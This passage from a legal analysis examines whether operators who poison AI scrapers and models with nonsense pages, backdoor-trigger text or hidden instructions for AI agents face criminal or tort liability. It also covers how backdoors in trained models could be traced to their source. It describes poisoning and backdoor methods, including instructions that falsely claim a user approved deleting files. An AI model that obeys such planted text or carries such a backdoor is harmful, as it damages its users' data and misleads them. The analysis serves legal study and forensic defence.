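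The Supreme Court took a similar approach to a federal carjacking law. LexPlug's *Holloway v. United States* describes three robberies in which an armed man threatened to shoot drivers unless they handed over their keys. The statute required an intent to kill or seriously injure, and the Court held that being prepared to do so if necessary was enough. Thomas (1999), dissenting in *Holloway v. United States*, objected that the statute did not define "intent" and that the federal criminal code had no general definition to fill the gap. The CFAA does not define "intent" either.

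A prosecutor would say that the robots.txt condition only determines who the victims are. The defence has a good answer, because the majority in *Holloway* was concerned with conditions that a defendant has no right to impose. A robber has no right to demand a car, but website operators are generally free to ask strangers not to copy their pages, and a scraper that complies loses nothing it owns. A right to keep someone out doesn't necessarily include a right to damage their property if they come in, but that is a question of justification rather than intent.

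Katyal (1996), in *Probable Failure of Conditional Purpose*, criticised the *Model Penal Code* for treating conditional and unconditional purposes alike. The criticism has some force when the condition is unlikely to occur, but here the condition is that a scraper ignores robots.txt, which scrapers often do. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, describe their compliance as selective.

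The condition probably matters most before it has been met. Holloway's accomplice hadn't shot anyone, so prosecutors could rely only on a conditional intention. Once a scraper has ignored robots.txt and the server sends it harmful pages, the condition has been met, and the operator intends to harm that scraper's owner.

### Harm to a model the operator never had in mind

The scraper that ignored robots.txt may not belong to the company that trains the model. The scraper might supply a public dataset that a university uses to build a medical model. The university has not ignored any instructions, and the website's operator may never have heard of it.

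Under the doctrine of transferred intent, someone who shoots at one person and hits another is treated as having intended to hit the second. The doctrine usually applies only when the harm is of the same kind. In the English case *R v Pembliton* (1874), a man threw a stone at people he had been fighting and broke a window. The court quashed his conviction for damaging the window because an intention to hurt people didn't transfer to property.

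In the case of the 300 pages, an intention to corrupt one company's model could transfer fairly easily to the university's, since both harms are damage to data or programs. It wouldn't transfer to a patient who received bad advice. To punish the injury itself as an intentional crime, a prosecutor would need separate proof that the operator meant to hurt someone. However, the CFAA allows up to 20 years in prison for someone who knowingly or recklessly causes serious bodily injury through intentional damage.

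The defence could argue that courts shouldn't extend a doctrine developed for bullets and stones to data that strangers can copy indefinitely. One page might end up in hundreds of models, and the doctrine would treat the operator as having intended to damage them all. But a prosecutor may not need the doctrine. The damage provision refers to "a protected computer", not to one the offender had chosen, and the British Act expressly doesn't require the offender to have a particular computer in mind. An intent to damage AI systems in general would therefore include the university's model.

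*Carlson* is the closest US case here. Carlson had put other people's addresses in the "from" field of his mass emails, so thousands of undeliverable messages bounced back to them. He said he never meant to flood their inboxes, but the court allowed the jury to infer that he did from how much he knew about email. It didn't rely on transferred intent. An operator who knew less about how datasets circulate would have a better chance with the same defence.

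Scripts that freeze browsers create a similar problem. Nagy said that some crawlers use malware to work through real people's browsers, so a script meant for a scraping company might crash the computer of someone who doesn't know it is being used for scraping. An operator who knows of this risk is at least reckless about harming such people.

Operators will also find it increasingly hard to claim that nobody warned them. In January 2026 a participant in the Poison Fountain thread asked what would happen if someone sought medical advice from a poisoned model and died. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warned in August of "a huge risk of collateral damage". To prove recklessness, though, a prosecutor would have to show that the operator was aware of the risk, not just that others had discussed it.

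### An operator who doubts that the poison works

Many people who publish poison suspect it is useless. Xe Iaso, who created the scraper-blocking program Anubis, says in The Decoder's *A developer focused on stopping AI bots...* that poison doesn't work but "makes you feel good".

If the pages do no damage, the possible CFAA charge is attempt, which requires a substantial step towards the offence and an intention to commit it, not just recklessness. An operator who agrees with Iaso and publishes nonsense as a gesture isn't trying to damage a model, so there is no attempt. A prosecutor would ask why the operator went to the trouble, and the operator could answer that the pages expressed anger or helped to detect crawlers.

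An operator can intend damage without expecting to cause it, just as a person who fires at a distant target may intend a hit while thinking it unlikely. Nepenthes' maker told Ars Technica, "Let's fight back, even if it's not successful", and also said he hoped to do as much damage as possible. An operator who adopted both statements would probably have the necessary purpose despite doubting success.

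An operator usually can't defend against an attempt charge by showing that the plan could never have worked. Under the *Model Penal Code* and English law, courts generally judge an attempt by the facts as the defendant believed them to be. Nagy said that 200 bad pages could "pretty much" kill a model, but the backdoor experiment needed 250 specially written documents, and its models produced gibberish only after a trigger. An operator who believed Nagy's exaggeration and published nonsense to ruin a model would have a more clearly criminal intention than one who had read the research carefully.

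The *Model Penal Code* lets a court reduce or dismiss a charge if the conduct was so unlikely to succeed that neither it nor the person posed a public danger. Version A, with its 300 pages of nonsense, is a good candidate for this, but Version B isn't, because backdoors have worked in experiments.

### Jokes and false stories written for people

A satirist who invents a story for human readers doesn't intend damage under the CFAA when a chatbot repeats it as fact, even if the satirist knows that chatbots sometimes miss jokes. Even recklessness would be hard to prove, because the risk must be unreasonable and publishing satire is an ordinary activity.

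The prosecution's argument improves if the operator learns that a model is repeating the story and leaves it up. The server sends a new copy to each scraper that requests the page, so some transmissions would happen after the operator knew of the problem. But the operator may have left it up so that people could keep reading the joke, and knowing about a side effect is not the same as acting for the purpose of causing it. One false answer also may not count as damage.

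According to AdNews, one of the Reddit posts claiming that Donald Trump had died of rabies gave the vice president's age as 205 and cited an article written in red crayon on a Waffle House colouring sheet. Hardly any human reader would believe it, which supports Reddit's view that the group is satirical. But the post appeared in a group devoted to data poisoning, so a prosecutor could argue that it was meant to mislead AI systems as well as amuse people.

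If an operator copied those posts to their own website, the best clue to their intent would be the audience they chose. A page that appears in the site's menu and goes to every visitor looks like a joke, but it would be much harder to explain as one if the server showed it only to scrapers.

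## Could the AI company sue for trespass, deception or negligence?

A developer could bring all three claims, but it would probably struggle with each unless the operator's pages had measurably impaired its computers or its model. Trespass to chattels is the most promising claim. A deception claim fails unless a person or machine relied on a false statement, and a negligence claim usually requires damage to property, not just lost money. In the United States these torts are mainly state law, so the answers vary by state. California's courts decided many of the leading computer cases, and English judges have examined most closely whether a machine can be deceived.

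### Trespass before and after *Intel v. Hamidi*

Trespass to chattels is the tort of intentionally interfering with another's movable property. It had almost fallen out of use in California when the state's Court of Appeal applied it to a phone company's computers in *Thrifty-Tel, Inc. v. Bezenek* (1996). Two teenage brothers had been guessing codes to get free long-distance calls. One automated the search, and his program made more than 1,300 calls in six or seven hours, which left some of the small company's customers without a line.

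In *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), Judge Whyte of the federal district court in Northern California applied the tort of trespass to chattels to a scraper. Bidder's Edge gathered listings from more than a hundred auction sites so that shoppers could search them together. It sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day, which eBay estimated was at most 1.53% of its traffic. eBay used its robots.txt file to prohibit such automated visits and blocked 169 of the IP addresses they came from, but Bidder's Edge got around the blocks.

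Judge Whyte asked whether Bidder's Edge had intentionally interfered with eBay's computers without authorization, and whether this had caused damage. The harm so far was slight, and eBay couldn't show that it had lost any customers. He was more worried that other companies would copy Bidder's Edge and that their combined crawling would slow or crash the site, so he ordered Bidder's Edge to stop crawling it until the trial.

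Three years later, the Supreme Court of California made the harm requirement much stricter in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six mass emails criticising the company to thousands of its employees over 21 months. Intel had no evidence that the emails slowed its computers. It complained about distracted staff and the time technicians spent trying to block the messages.

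The court ruled against Intel by four votes to three, according to Samson's online library of internet cases. The majority held that an electronic message is a trespass only if it damages the receiving computer system or impairs its functioning, and Intel's computers had worked as intended. It rejected the theory of "impairment by content", which treated the emails' effect on readers as an injury to the computers. The majority compared this to calling the distress caused by a nasty letter an injury to the mailbox. It read *eBay* as a case about threatened overload, and said that merely using someone else's computer isn't enough for trespass.

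### Slowed servers and altered models

A tarpit that ties up a developer's crawler is the easiest kind of poisoning to fit within *Hamidi*, because the complaint is about how a computer functions. The site's operator would argue that the crawler caused the problem by requesting page after page. A judge might reject that argument because the operator built an endless maze of pages to trap crawlers.

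Harm is harder to prove. The developer must have lost the use of its computers for long enough that the loss can be estimated, and if it sensibly limits the pages it scrapes per site, the loss will be tiny. The developer could argue, as eBay did, that others will imitate the defendant. Intel had not shown that others were likely to copy Hamidi, whereas anyone can install tarpit software and its makers want them to. But fear of future tarpits supports an order to stop, not compensation. A judge might also ask why the developer needs an order when it can stop visiting the site, whereas eBay had tried to keep Bidder's Edge away and failed.

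*eBay* is also an awkward case for a developer to rely on, because the plaintiff was a website suing a scraper. Judge Whyte held that a site open to the public can still set conditions on access, and that Bidder's Edge had broken them. If a developer's scraper had ignored robots.txt, the website's operator could cite the same decision in a counterclaim.

Atkinson (2025), in *In the Mood to Exclude*, wants courts to revive the tort for that purpose. He points out that the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, treats a loss of value as harm even if the property is physically intact. He argues that AI companies reduce a website's value by drawing away its visitors. If judges accepted this argument, it would also help AI developers, since a model with a known backdoor is worth less even if it passes every ordinary test.

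It is uncertain whether a backdoor counts as an injury under the present rule. In version B, where the 300 pages are written to plant one, the operator would argue that the training software worked as its designers intended and that any harm came from the content of the text. But the content in *Hamidi* affected people, while backdoor text changes the numbers stored in the model, which makes it more like a virus. According to a summary by the law firm Severson, a later California claim over copied computer files failed because the files were not corrupted and their owners could use them as before. That leaves room for a claim over corrupted files. The developer would still face the objection, which also arises under the CFAA, that its model never existed in a clean state.

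Possession may also be a problem. Trespass protects whoever possesses the property, and many developers rent their computers from cloud companies, so they might have to argue that the model itself is the chattel. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that copyright mostly doesn't protect the numbers that make up a model, and that it is far from clear what other rights a company has in them. The lack of copyright needn't defeat the claim, because trespass doesn't require it, but the developer does need some property right in what was damaged.

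### Conversion of a model

Conversion is interference with property so serious that the defendant must pay its full value. Courts traditionally limited it to tangible things and the rights they represent, such as shares represented by a certificate. The judges in *Thrifty-Tel* avoided deciding whether conversion covers purely electronic interests. In 2007 New York's highest court accepted that a person can convert electronic records, while the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, refused to extend the English tort to intangible property.

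Atkinson discusses a more flexible test, which a federal appeals court applied to internet domain names in 2003. The claimed interest must be precisely defined, someone must be able to control it exclusively, and the claimant must have a legitimate claim to that exclusive control. A developer that keeps its model on private servers might meet this test, but one that has released its model for anyone to download would have trouble showing exclusive control.

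Even then, the operator in version B hasn't taken the model, and the developer can still use it and sell access to it. A court would probably make the operator pay the model's full value only if the poison had ruined it almost completely.

### Can anyone lie to a scraper?

Deceit, which American courts usually call fraud, requires a false statement, and a lot of poison doesn't contain one. For example, there is no factual claim in nonsense text or in a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Poison Fountain's sample program did contain a false statement, because it gave the wrong radius for the Earth. The hidden instructions in version C are commands, but they might include a lie, such as that the agent's user has already approved deleting the files.

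People can also make false statements through their conduct. The California Court of Appeal held that the brothers in *Thrifty-Tel* implied they were authorized customers when they used a confidential access code. An operator who shows people one page and sends scrapers a different one from the same address may likewise be implying that the scraper has received the real page.

The next difficulty is reliance, because no employee reads most of the pages in a training set. Courts in California and England have accepted that a machine can rely on a statement for its owner. The judges in *Thrifty-Tel* treated the company's network as its agent or the legal equivalent, and compared it to a cash machine that the bank has programmed to pay anyone with the right card and number.

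Out-Law News' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court* describes an English case in which a company called Fleetpro ordered 217 discounted Renaults through a scheme for airline pilots, although only three of the buyers qualified. A Renault assistant typed the orders, with their discount code, into the computer system. Judge Richard Seymour saw no objection to holding that a person can make a fraudulent statement to a machine, if the machine's owner has set it up to treat false information differently from true information.

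That condition is a serious problem for a developer because ordinary filters don't check facts. They would have treated Poison Fountain's program the same way if it had used the correct radius, and the developer would have trained on it in the same way.

A recent English judgment shows how costly indifference to a document's contents can be. In *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (High Court of Justice, 2025), the Danish tax authority (SKAT) sued over 4,170 refund claims connected with share trading. It had paid about £1.4 billion on them, and none was valid. The employee who processed them checked that the right documents were there and the figures matched, but it wasn't his job to consider what the documents said about entitlement.

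SKAT argued that even if the employee hadn't relied on the documents, its system had. Mr Justice Andrew Baker rejected this, partly because SKAT had produced no evidence about how people designed the system or what they expected to learn from the forms. The refunds in the case also amounted to 75% of all the tax on one year's dividend from the brewer Carlsberg, which he thought impossible if SKAT's processes had been meant to identify the people entitled to refunds. He also thought most of the alleged false statements had never been made.

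Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026) concludes that companies unable to explain how their AI systems work will struggle to prove that someone deceived them. The Court of Appeal is due to hear SKAT's appeal in March 2027. Until then, a developer's best evidence would be design documents showing that it chose its sources for accuracy. If it gave extra weight to medical journals, for example, and an operator falsely presented a site as one, the developer could show that its system had relied on the lie. An even better example is an AI agent that deletes files because of a false statement on a page that the user has approved the deletion, since the agent might well have refused otherwise.

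### Was the reliance justified, and did the operator want it?

In California the reliance must also be justified. Advocate's *The fundamentals in establishing a fraud case* explains that whether reliance was reasonable is ordinarily a question of fact. A company that collects billions of pages knows that many of them are wrong, and it has little reason to trust an anonymous page in a directory closed to scrapers. In English law, by contrast, a fraudster can't escape liability by showing that the victim should have spotted the fraud, as Baker noted in the High Court of Justice.

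The operator must also have intended the developer, or a group that includes it, to rely on the statement. An operator who disallows the directory in robots.txt appears to want the opposite. In version B, the developer has a good reply, because the operator's plan depends on some scraper ignoring the file. That reply doesn't work against a satirist or someone who only wants to make scrapers leave.

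A developer that trains on a dataset compiled by someone else is in an even weaker position. In *Mirkin v. Wasserman*, investors claimed that false statements about a company had inflated the price of its shares. The Supreme Court of California required investors suing for deceit to have actually relied on the statements, and paying the inflated price was not enough. A developer that never collected the operator's page would have to show that the page's statement reached it through the dataset's compilers, and that the operator had reason to expect this.

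A claim for negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless false statements, faces the same obstacles. Someone must still have relied on the statement, and SKAT's one claim of this type failed along with the rest. Courts also tend to limit the tort to people who supply information to a known person or small group for a particular purpose, as an accountant might for a client's lender. An operator who publishes to the whole internet hasn't taken on that role.

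### Negligence and purely financial loss

An AI developer suing a website operator for negligence would struggle to establish the first element, a duty of care. Negligence might otherwise suit a case where the operator was merely careless, because it doesn't require intent or a false statement. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Atkinson and Morrison, 2024) lists negligence among the seven most common claims in 29 lawsuits against AI companies.

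No reported decision appears to settle whether a website operator owes a duty to an uninvited scraper. The closest comparison may be with trespassers on land. Traditionally, occupiers owed trespassers little more than a duty not to injure them deliberately or recklessly. California replaced that approach in 1968 with a general duty of reasonable care. England now gives trespassers some protection against personal injury, but none against damage to their property. A website isn't land, but judges would probably hesitate to make operators keep their pages safe for scrapers they have tried to exclude. If the duty covered every page, bloggers might be liable to AI companies for accidental factual errors.

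Even if the publisher owed the developer a duty of care, the economic loss rule may bar the claim. Negligence law compensates people for injury and property damage, and for the financial losses that result, but usually not for financial loss alone. Without this limit, one careless act could make a person liable to a vast number of businesses.

The English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) illustrates which lost profits can be recovered in negligence. Contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a steelworks. The owner recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It could not recover the £1,767 it would have earned from four more batches while the power was off, because that loss did not result from damage to its property.

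A spoiled training run looks rather like the spoiled metal. If a court treats the model's altered numbers as damaged property, the developer could claim the cost of repairing the model and perhaps some of the profit that model would have earned, but not the profit lost because its next model came out late. If the numbers aren't property, the whole loss is financial and the developer probably gets nothing. US courts have disagreed about a similar point in insurance cases. A federal court in Arizona decided in 2000 that losing data and functionality could be physical damage, but in 2003 the Fourth Circuit held that data and software are not tangible property.

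California makes an exception when the parties have a special relationship, such as a builder and the restaurant he is renovating. An operator and a scraper have no dealings beyond a request and a reply. Negligence is therefore of little use to the developer. Careless operators mostly serve nonsense, as in version A, which does too little harm to be worth suing over. Operators who do real damage usually intend it, so the intentional torts fit better.

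### Interference with business

The majority in *Hamidi* suggested that a company in a similar case might be able to sue for interference with its contracts or business prospects instead. These torts protect relationships, so the developer wouldn't have to show that its computers were harmed. It would have to prove that the operator knew about its customer relationships and disrupted them. It would also have to prove that the operator intended the disruption or knew it was substantially certain to happen. For interference with prospects, California also requires the operator's conduct to be wrongful in some other way, such as breaking a statute.

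These torts fit version C best. An operator who writes instructions for AI agents knows that the agents work for customers. If an agent wipes its user's files, the user may cancel the subscription and demand a refund, and the wiping is wrongful in itself. In version B, the developer may not lose any customers until somebody triggers the backdoor. Version A wouldn't disrupt any relationship that the developer could identify.

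The English version of the tort is narrower because the operator must use unlawful means that interfere with a third party's freedom to deal with the developer. A user who has lost files may not want to renew the subscription, but is still free to do so.

### Intentional harm without a named tort

Section 870 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts covers harm that fits none of the usual categories. It makes a person liable for intentionally injuring someone if the conduct was "generally culpable and not justifiable under the circumstances". A court weighs the seriousness of the harm, the interests the defendant was pursuing, the means and the motive. Poison Fountain's operators are obvious candidates for such a claim because they have said they want to damage machine intelligence.

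However, many states have not adopted this tort. New York has, but it requires the defendant to have acted purely out of malice and the claimant to itemise its losses. Few operators act from malice alone. An artist may also want licence fees, and others may want to protect a server or sincerely believe that AI is dangerous. Any of these motives could defeat the claim. Courts also dislike claimants using the tort to revive a claim that has failed under another tort, so a developer that lost in trespass because its computers were unharmed might not be able to use this one instead.

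### What the developer could recover

| Claim | Compensation available | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trespass to chattels | Cost of the impairment or the loss of use | Nothing for harmless contact |
| Conversion | Full value of the property | Only for very serious interference |
| Deceit | Losses caused by relying on the statement | Nothing if the claimant is no worse off |
| Negligence | Property damage and the losses that follow from it | Usually nothing for purely financial loss |
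| Interference with business | Profits lost from the disrupted relationships | The developer must identify those relationships |
| Section 870 | Proven losses | New York requires an itemised list |

A US court may add punitive damages if the operator acted maliciously or fraudulently, and may order the operator to take the pages down. But courts in these cases have looked closely at the sums companies claimed. eBay calculated damages of between $45,323 and $61,804 by charging Bidder's Edge a share of the cost of running its whole system. Judge Whyte said California law allowed damages only for actual harm. In the same way, a developer couldn't bill an operator for a share of its total training budget proportional to the operator's 300 pages.

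In *Thrifty-Tel*, the trial judge awarded the company $33,720 based on its standard charge for hackers. The California Court of Appeal sent the case back because the company had to prove its actual losses. The court also barred recovery for the automated calls because the company had already traced an earlier round of hacking to the boys' home and never contacted their parents. A developer that identifies a poisoned site but keeps scraping it could lose part of its claim for the same reason. In the pilots' discount case, Out-Law News reports, Renault proved the deception but lost because it had made a profit on every car.

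The amount a developer could recover for trespass depends heavily on whether it catches the pages before training. Suppose, using the invented prices from the CFAA example, that it finds the backdoor after training and spends $8,000 investigating it and $20,000 on further training to weaken it. If the altered model counts as injured property, a trespass claim could reach $28,000. If filters catch the pages before training, the developer may recover nothing for its engineers' time, because *Hamidi* held that the cost of preventing an injury isn't an injury.

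### Which claims are strongest?

The table ranks the developer's claims under US law from 1 (strongest) to 6 (weakest), assuming the developer can prove which website caused the harm. The claims are untested, so the ranks are a judgement, and even a highly ranked claim could fail.

| Claim | A: nonsense | B: backdoor text | C: hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trespass to chattels | 1 | 1 | 2 |
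| Section 870 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Interference with business | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Negligence | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Deceit | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Conversion | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In version A, every claim would probably fail for lack of measurable harm. Trespass is the strongest only because a similar site with endless pages might slow a crawler enough to count as harm. An operator acting purely from spite might fall within section 870, but the developer would have no loss worth claiming. Deceit is almost hopeless because nonsense text makes no factual claim, and so is conversion because the developer keeps everything it had.

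Under Version B, the developer has a real argument in trespass if it can show that the backdoor works and persuade the court to treat the altered model as impaired property. If the court refuses, Section 870 could help, but only in a state that recognises the tort it describes and against an operator who acted only out of malice. An interference claim requires a lost customer. Negligence depends on the same property argument as trespass, and on a duty that no court has yet recognised. Deceit is a weaker claim than these because the truth of the text made no difference to the developer's system.

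In Version C, interference ranks first because the operator deliberately turns the developer's product against the developer's customers. Trespass would rank first instead if the agent ran on the developer's servers and damaged data there. Deceit moves up to third if the instructions contain a lie that the agent acted on. All of these claims are difficult for the developer because the deleted files belonged to the user, so the developer's own loss may amount to a few refunds.

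## Can harm inside a trained model be traced to one website?

With the methods available in late 2026, a developer can sometimes prove that a website's pages were in its training data, but will rarely be able to prove that they caused a particular fault in the model. A court would have to consider whether the pages helped to produce the harm (factual cause) and whether the connection is close enough to make the site's operator responsible (legal cause, which American lawyers often call proximate cause). For training poisoning, factual cause is usually harder to prove, especially when several sites have published similar pages.

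### The but-for test and its exceptions

The usual test of factual cause is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this test strictly in a criminal case, *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Joshua Banka died after taking several drugs, including heroin that Marcus Burrage had sold him. A federal statute set a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" the use of an illegally supplied drug. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to Banka's death, but neither could say that he would have lived without it.

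The Court held that "results from" ordinarily requires a but-for cause, and it reversed the conviction that carried the 20-year sentence. In the Court's example, a baseball team's 1–0 victory results from its only home run. If the team wins 5–2, nobody would say the victory resulted from an early home run it didn't need. But a but-for cause doesn't have to be the only cause. Poison can be a but-for cause of a sick man's death even if his diseases played a part, so long as he would have survived without the poison.

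The CFAA uses similar wording. Its damage provision applies to someone who causes damage "as a result of" a transmission, and a private claimant must have suffered damage or loss "by reason of" a violation. In *Burrage*, the Supreme Court listed "by reason of" among the phrases that require at least but-for causation.

Courts do make exceptions when causes overlap, most commonly when each of two causes would have been enough alone. If one person fatally stabs a man at the same moment as another fatally shoots him, both are generally liable, although he would have died if only one of them had attacked. The Court didn't decide whether to accept this exception, because no expert thought that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. It refused to accept a cause that merely contributed, partly because nobody could say whether a drug had to make death 50 percent more likely, or 15, or 5.

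Three months later, the Court was more flexible in *Paroline v. United States* (2014). Doyle Paroline had pleaded guilty to possessing images of child abuse, including two of the same victim. Thousands of other people had possessed images of her, and she asked for nearly $3.4 million for the harm done by the whole trade. Nobody could show that her losses would have been smaller if Paroline had not possessed the two images. The Court refused to make him pay the full amount, but held that he should still pay an amount reflecting his relative role, because Congress had clearly wanted such victims to be compensated.

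### Three sites and one backdoor

Suppose that a backdoor needs 250 poisoned documents, and that three unconnected websites, X, Y and Z, supply 200, 200 and 100 documents with the same trigger. Removing either X or Y would leave 300 documents, and removing Z would leave 400. The backdoor would therefore have appeared even if any one site had supplied nothing, so none of them is a but-for cause. Yet any two of the sites supply enough documents together, though no site does alone.

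In *Paroline*, the Court described an example with the same structure from the newer Restatement (Third) of Torts. Three people independently lean on a car and roll it off a cliff, although any two could have done it. The Restatement treats all three as factual causes because each belongs to a set that was sufficient to move the car.

| Test | Which sites caused the backdoor? |
|---|---|
| But-for cause | None, because at least 300 documents remain without any one site |
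| Separately sufficient causes | None, because no site supplied 250 |
| Sufficient sets, from the Restatement | All three |
| Combined conduct, proposed in a leading tort treatise | All three, because the but-for test would excuse each of them but not the group |
| Substantial or contributing factor | Possibly all three, since courts apply this test differently |
| Arkansas's criminal rule on overlapping causes | None, because the other two sites were clearly enough and each site alone clearly wasn't |

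A civil court that followed the Restatement could hold all three operators responsible, but a criminal court that followed *Burrage* would probably acquit them of causing damage. Prosecutors could still charge them with attempt, and the main British offence doesn't require actual impairment.

Small changes in the facts can reverse these results. If the developer's filters removed half of each site's documents, 100, 100 and 50 would remain, which total exactly 250. Each site would then be a but-for cause, even under *Burrage*, so an operator's guilt could depend on a filter the operator has never seen. On the original numbers, a fourth site with 10 documents would not be a cause under the Restatement's test, because adding them would not bring any combination of the other sites from below 250 up to 250 or more.

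A real threshold would also be much less certain than the figure of 250 suggests, because Souly and colleagues didn't test any number between 100, which failed, and 250. An expert could only estimate how likely 200 pages were to be enough, and the Court distrusted such evidence in *Burrage*.

If a court held all three operators responsible, it might have to divide the loss among them. Suppose the developer spent $28,000 on investigating and repairing the model. If the court divided that sum in proportion to the number of documents from each operator, X and Y would each pay 40%, or $11,200, and Z would pay 20%, or $5,600.

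The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the liability differently. It adds the sites in every possible order and, each time, assigns the blame to the one that completes the backdoor. Three sites can be added in six orders, and the second one added always completes the backdoor. Each site comes second in two orders, so each pays a third, about $9,333, although Z published half as many documents as each of the others. The Shapley value reflects how much each site mattered to the result, but the first method is easier to explain to a jury. The Court in *Paroline* warned against turning relative responsibility into a rigid formula.

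Despite the overlap, each site is a but-for cause of the expense of finding and deleting its own pages. The developer could seek that expense from that site's operator if it had a valid claim.

### What evidence could identify the source?

Server logs can show when a developer's scraper fetched an operator's pages, but not whether those pages passed the filters and were used to train the model. To establish that, the developer needs a copy of its final training text with the web address of each document. In 2018 Siva Kumar and colleagues warned that engineers weren't designing machine-learning systems for forensic investigation, and urged them to plan for logging and for responding to attacks.

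Even good records can point to the wrong site. Developers commonly remove duplicates, so if three sites published identical pages, the dataset might contain only one copy, under one site's address. That site's operator might have copied the page from someone else.

If a rare trigger phrase makes a model produce gibberish, the developer can search the training text for that phrase and see which sites used it. This is much harder if the trigger is ordinary, like the file path in the agent experiment by Hu and colleagues, because many innocent pages may contain it. The developer must also know what the trigger is. *ToxScreen* (2026) tests ways of recovering an unknown trigger from the model alone, for cases where an attacker has deleted the poisoned data or an auditor never had access to it. Recovering the phrase would prove that a backdoor exists, but wouldn't identify the author unless someone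 had kept a copy of the pages.

The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspect pages. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes this as the gold standard but infeasible to repeat for every training example. A lawsuit might need far fewer training runs because the developer could remove all of one website's pages at once. At the hypothetical price of $5 million per run, even one would cost far more than the $28,000 loss.

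The three-site case would be more expensive. The developer would need to train seven new models, at a cost of $35 million, to test every combination of X, Y and Z, including none of them. With ten sites, it would need 1,023 new models. Training also involves chance, so an expert might have to repeat each run to be sure that the missing pages explained the difference.

A developer might make this affordable by retraining a small model as a substitute, since model size hardly mattered in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The operator would reply that this result concerned one simple backdoor, and that larger models were more vulnerable in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. A judge might accept the small model as supporting evidence, but it would be weak proof on its own.

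### How well do statistical methods work?

Researchers have developed cheaper methods, known as training data attribution, that estimate a document's influence without retraining the model. Many are versions of the influence function, which can be written roughly as follows:

influence ≈ g(output) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

Here g is a gradient, a list showing how a small change to each number in the model would affect its error on a piece of text. The method compares the gradient for the suspicious output with the gradient for a training document. The document gets a high score if training on it pushes the model's numbers in a direction that makes the output more likely. The term H⁻¹ corrects for the model being more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others.

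These methods can perform badly when many documents teach the same thing, as poisoned pages do. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to a model with 4 billion parameters, so they knew which documents were the source of each answer. With one document per fact, a well-known method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, fewer than 10% of its 50 highest-ranked documents were correct, which in a lawsuit would mean more than 45 false leads. The accuracy of another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

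One reason is that the usual gradient shrinks as the model gives the correct next word a higher probability. At a probability of p, it equals (1 − p) times an alternative gradient that doesn't shrink in this way, so at 99% it is only 1% as large as the alternative. The few words that express the fact can therefore get tiny scores, which the method then averages with the scores of all the irrelevant words in the document.

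The researchers switched to the alternative gradient and counted only the highest-scoring words. In one test with 50 documents per fact, this raised a simple method's success from 1% to 100%. The improvement was smaller on an existing collection of factual texts. When the researchers removed the highest-ranked documents from that collection and retrained the model, its accuracy on the facts fell by 46% at most, so the methods had missed some documents that mattered.

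The main calculations took about 2,400 hours on graphics processors, for a fairly small model and artificial datasets. Yu and colleagues advised caution about using existing methods in the real world. They found that BM25, an old search method that matches words, did well throughout because the invented facts contained distinctive terms. A text search may therefore be better evidence of a backdoor with a rare trigger than a complicated influence score.

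Running these methods on large models is becoming easier. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can handle models with 110 billion parameters on four advanced processors. But each of those runs scored only 512 passages, and the researchers checked accuracy only on models with up to 7 billion parameters. They trained each of these models on 512 short passages, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. On GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.845, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking of the passages.

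That is a good result, but 512 short passages amount to about 65,000 tokens, whereas Hu and colleagues used 100 billion to test backdoors. Liu and colleagues also measured small changes in prediction error rather than whether a model had a backdoor. MAGIC, a competing method, scored almost as well on GPT-2, at 0.833. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that MAGIC needs a lot of computation when researchers want to explain many outputs separately, which may be less of a problem in a lawsuit about one backdoor.

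Other work gives a defence lawyer plenty to use in cross-examination. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites research that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate on larger networks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that the estimates can correspond weakly to the actual effect of removing or reweighting the data. US federal judges can exclude unreliable expert evidence, and the factors they may consider include a method's known error rate.

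*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes a method closer to a real investigation, which starts with malicious code that a model has suggested and looks for the training examples responsible. Earlier methods that sorted examples into clusters failed because the poisoned code looked harmless, so the new method relies on similarities between the malicious suggestion and the poison. However, it searches fine-tuning data, which is used to train an existing model further and is usually far smaller than a collection of web pages.

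A perfect method wouldn't settle the three-site case either. If it measured the effect of removing one site at a time, it would correctly score X, Y and Z at zero. The court would still have to decide whether the law requires a but-for cause.

### A backdoor that needs clean data

In November 2026, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with no visible effect on their own can create a backdoor when a developer mixes them with clean data. They told a model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German.

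The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written, without the German instruction, for other users. The new copy answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if they mentioned Michael, and none if they didn't. Longer training didn't explain the result, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German.

The likely explanation is that every poisoned example contained both Michael's name and a list of numbers, so the model couldn't tell which of them went with German. The clean examples contained lists without German, which left the name as the better explanation. The researchers expressed this as a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor:

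L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

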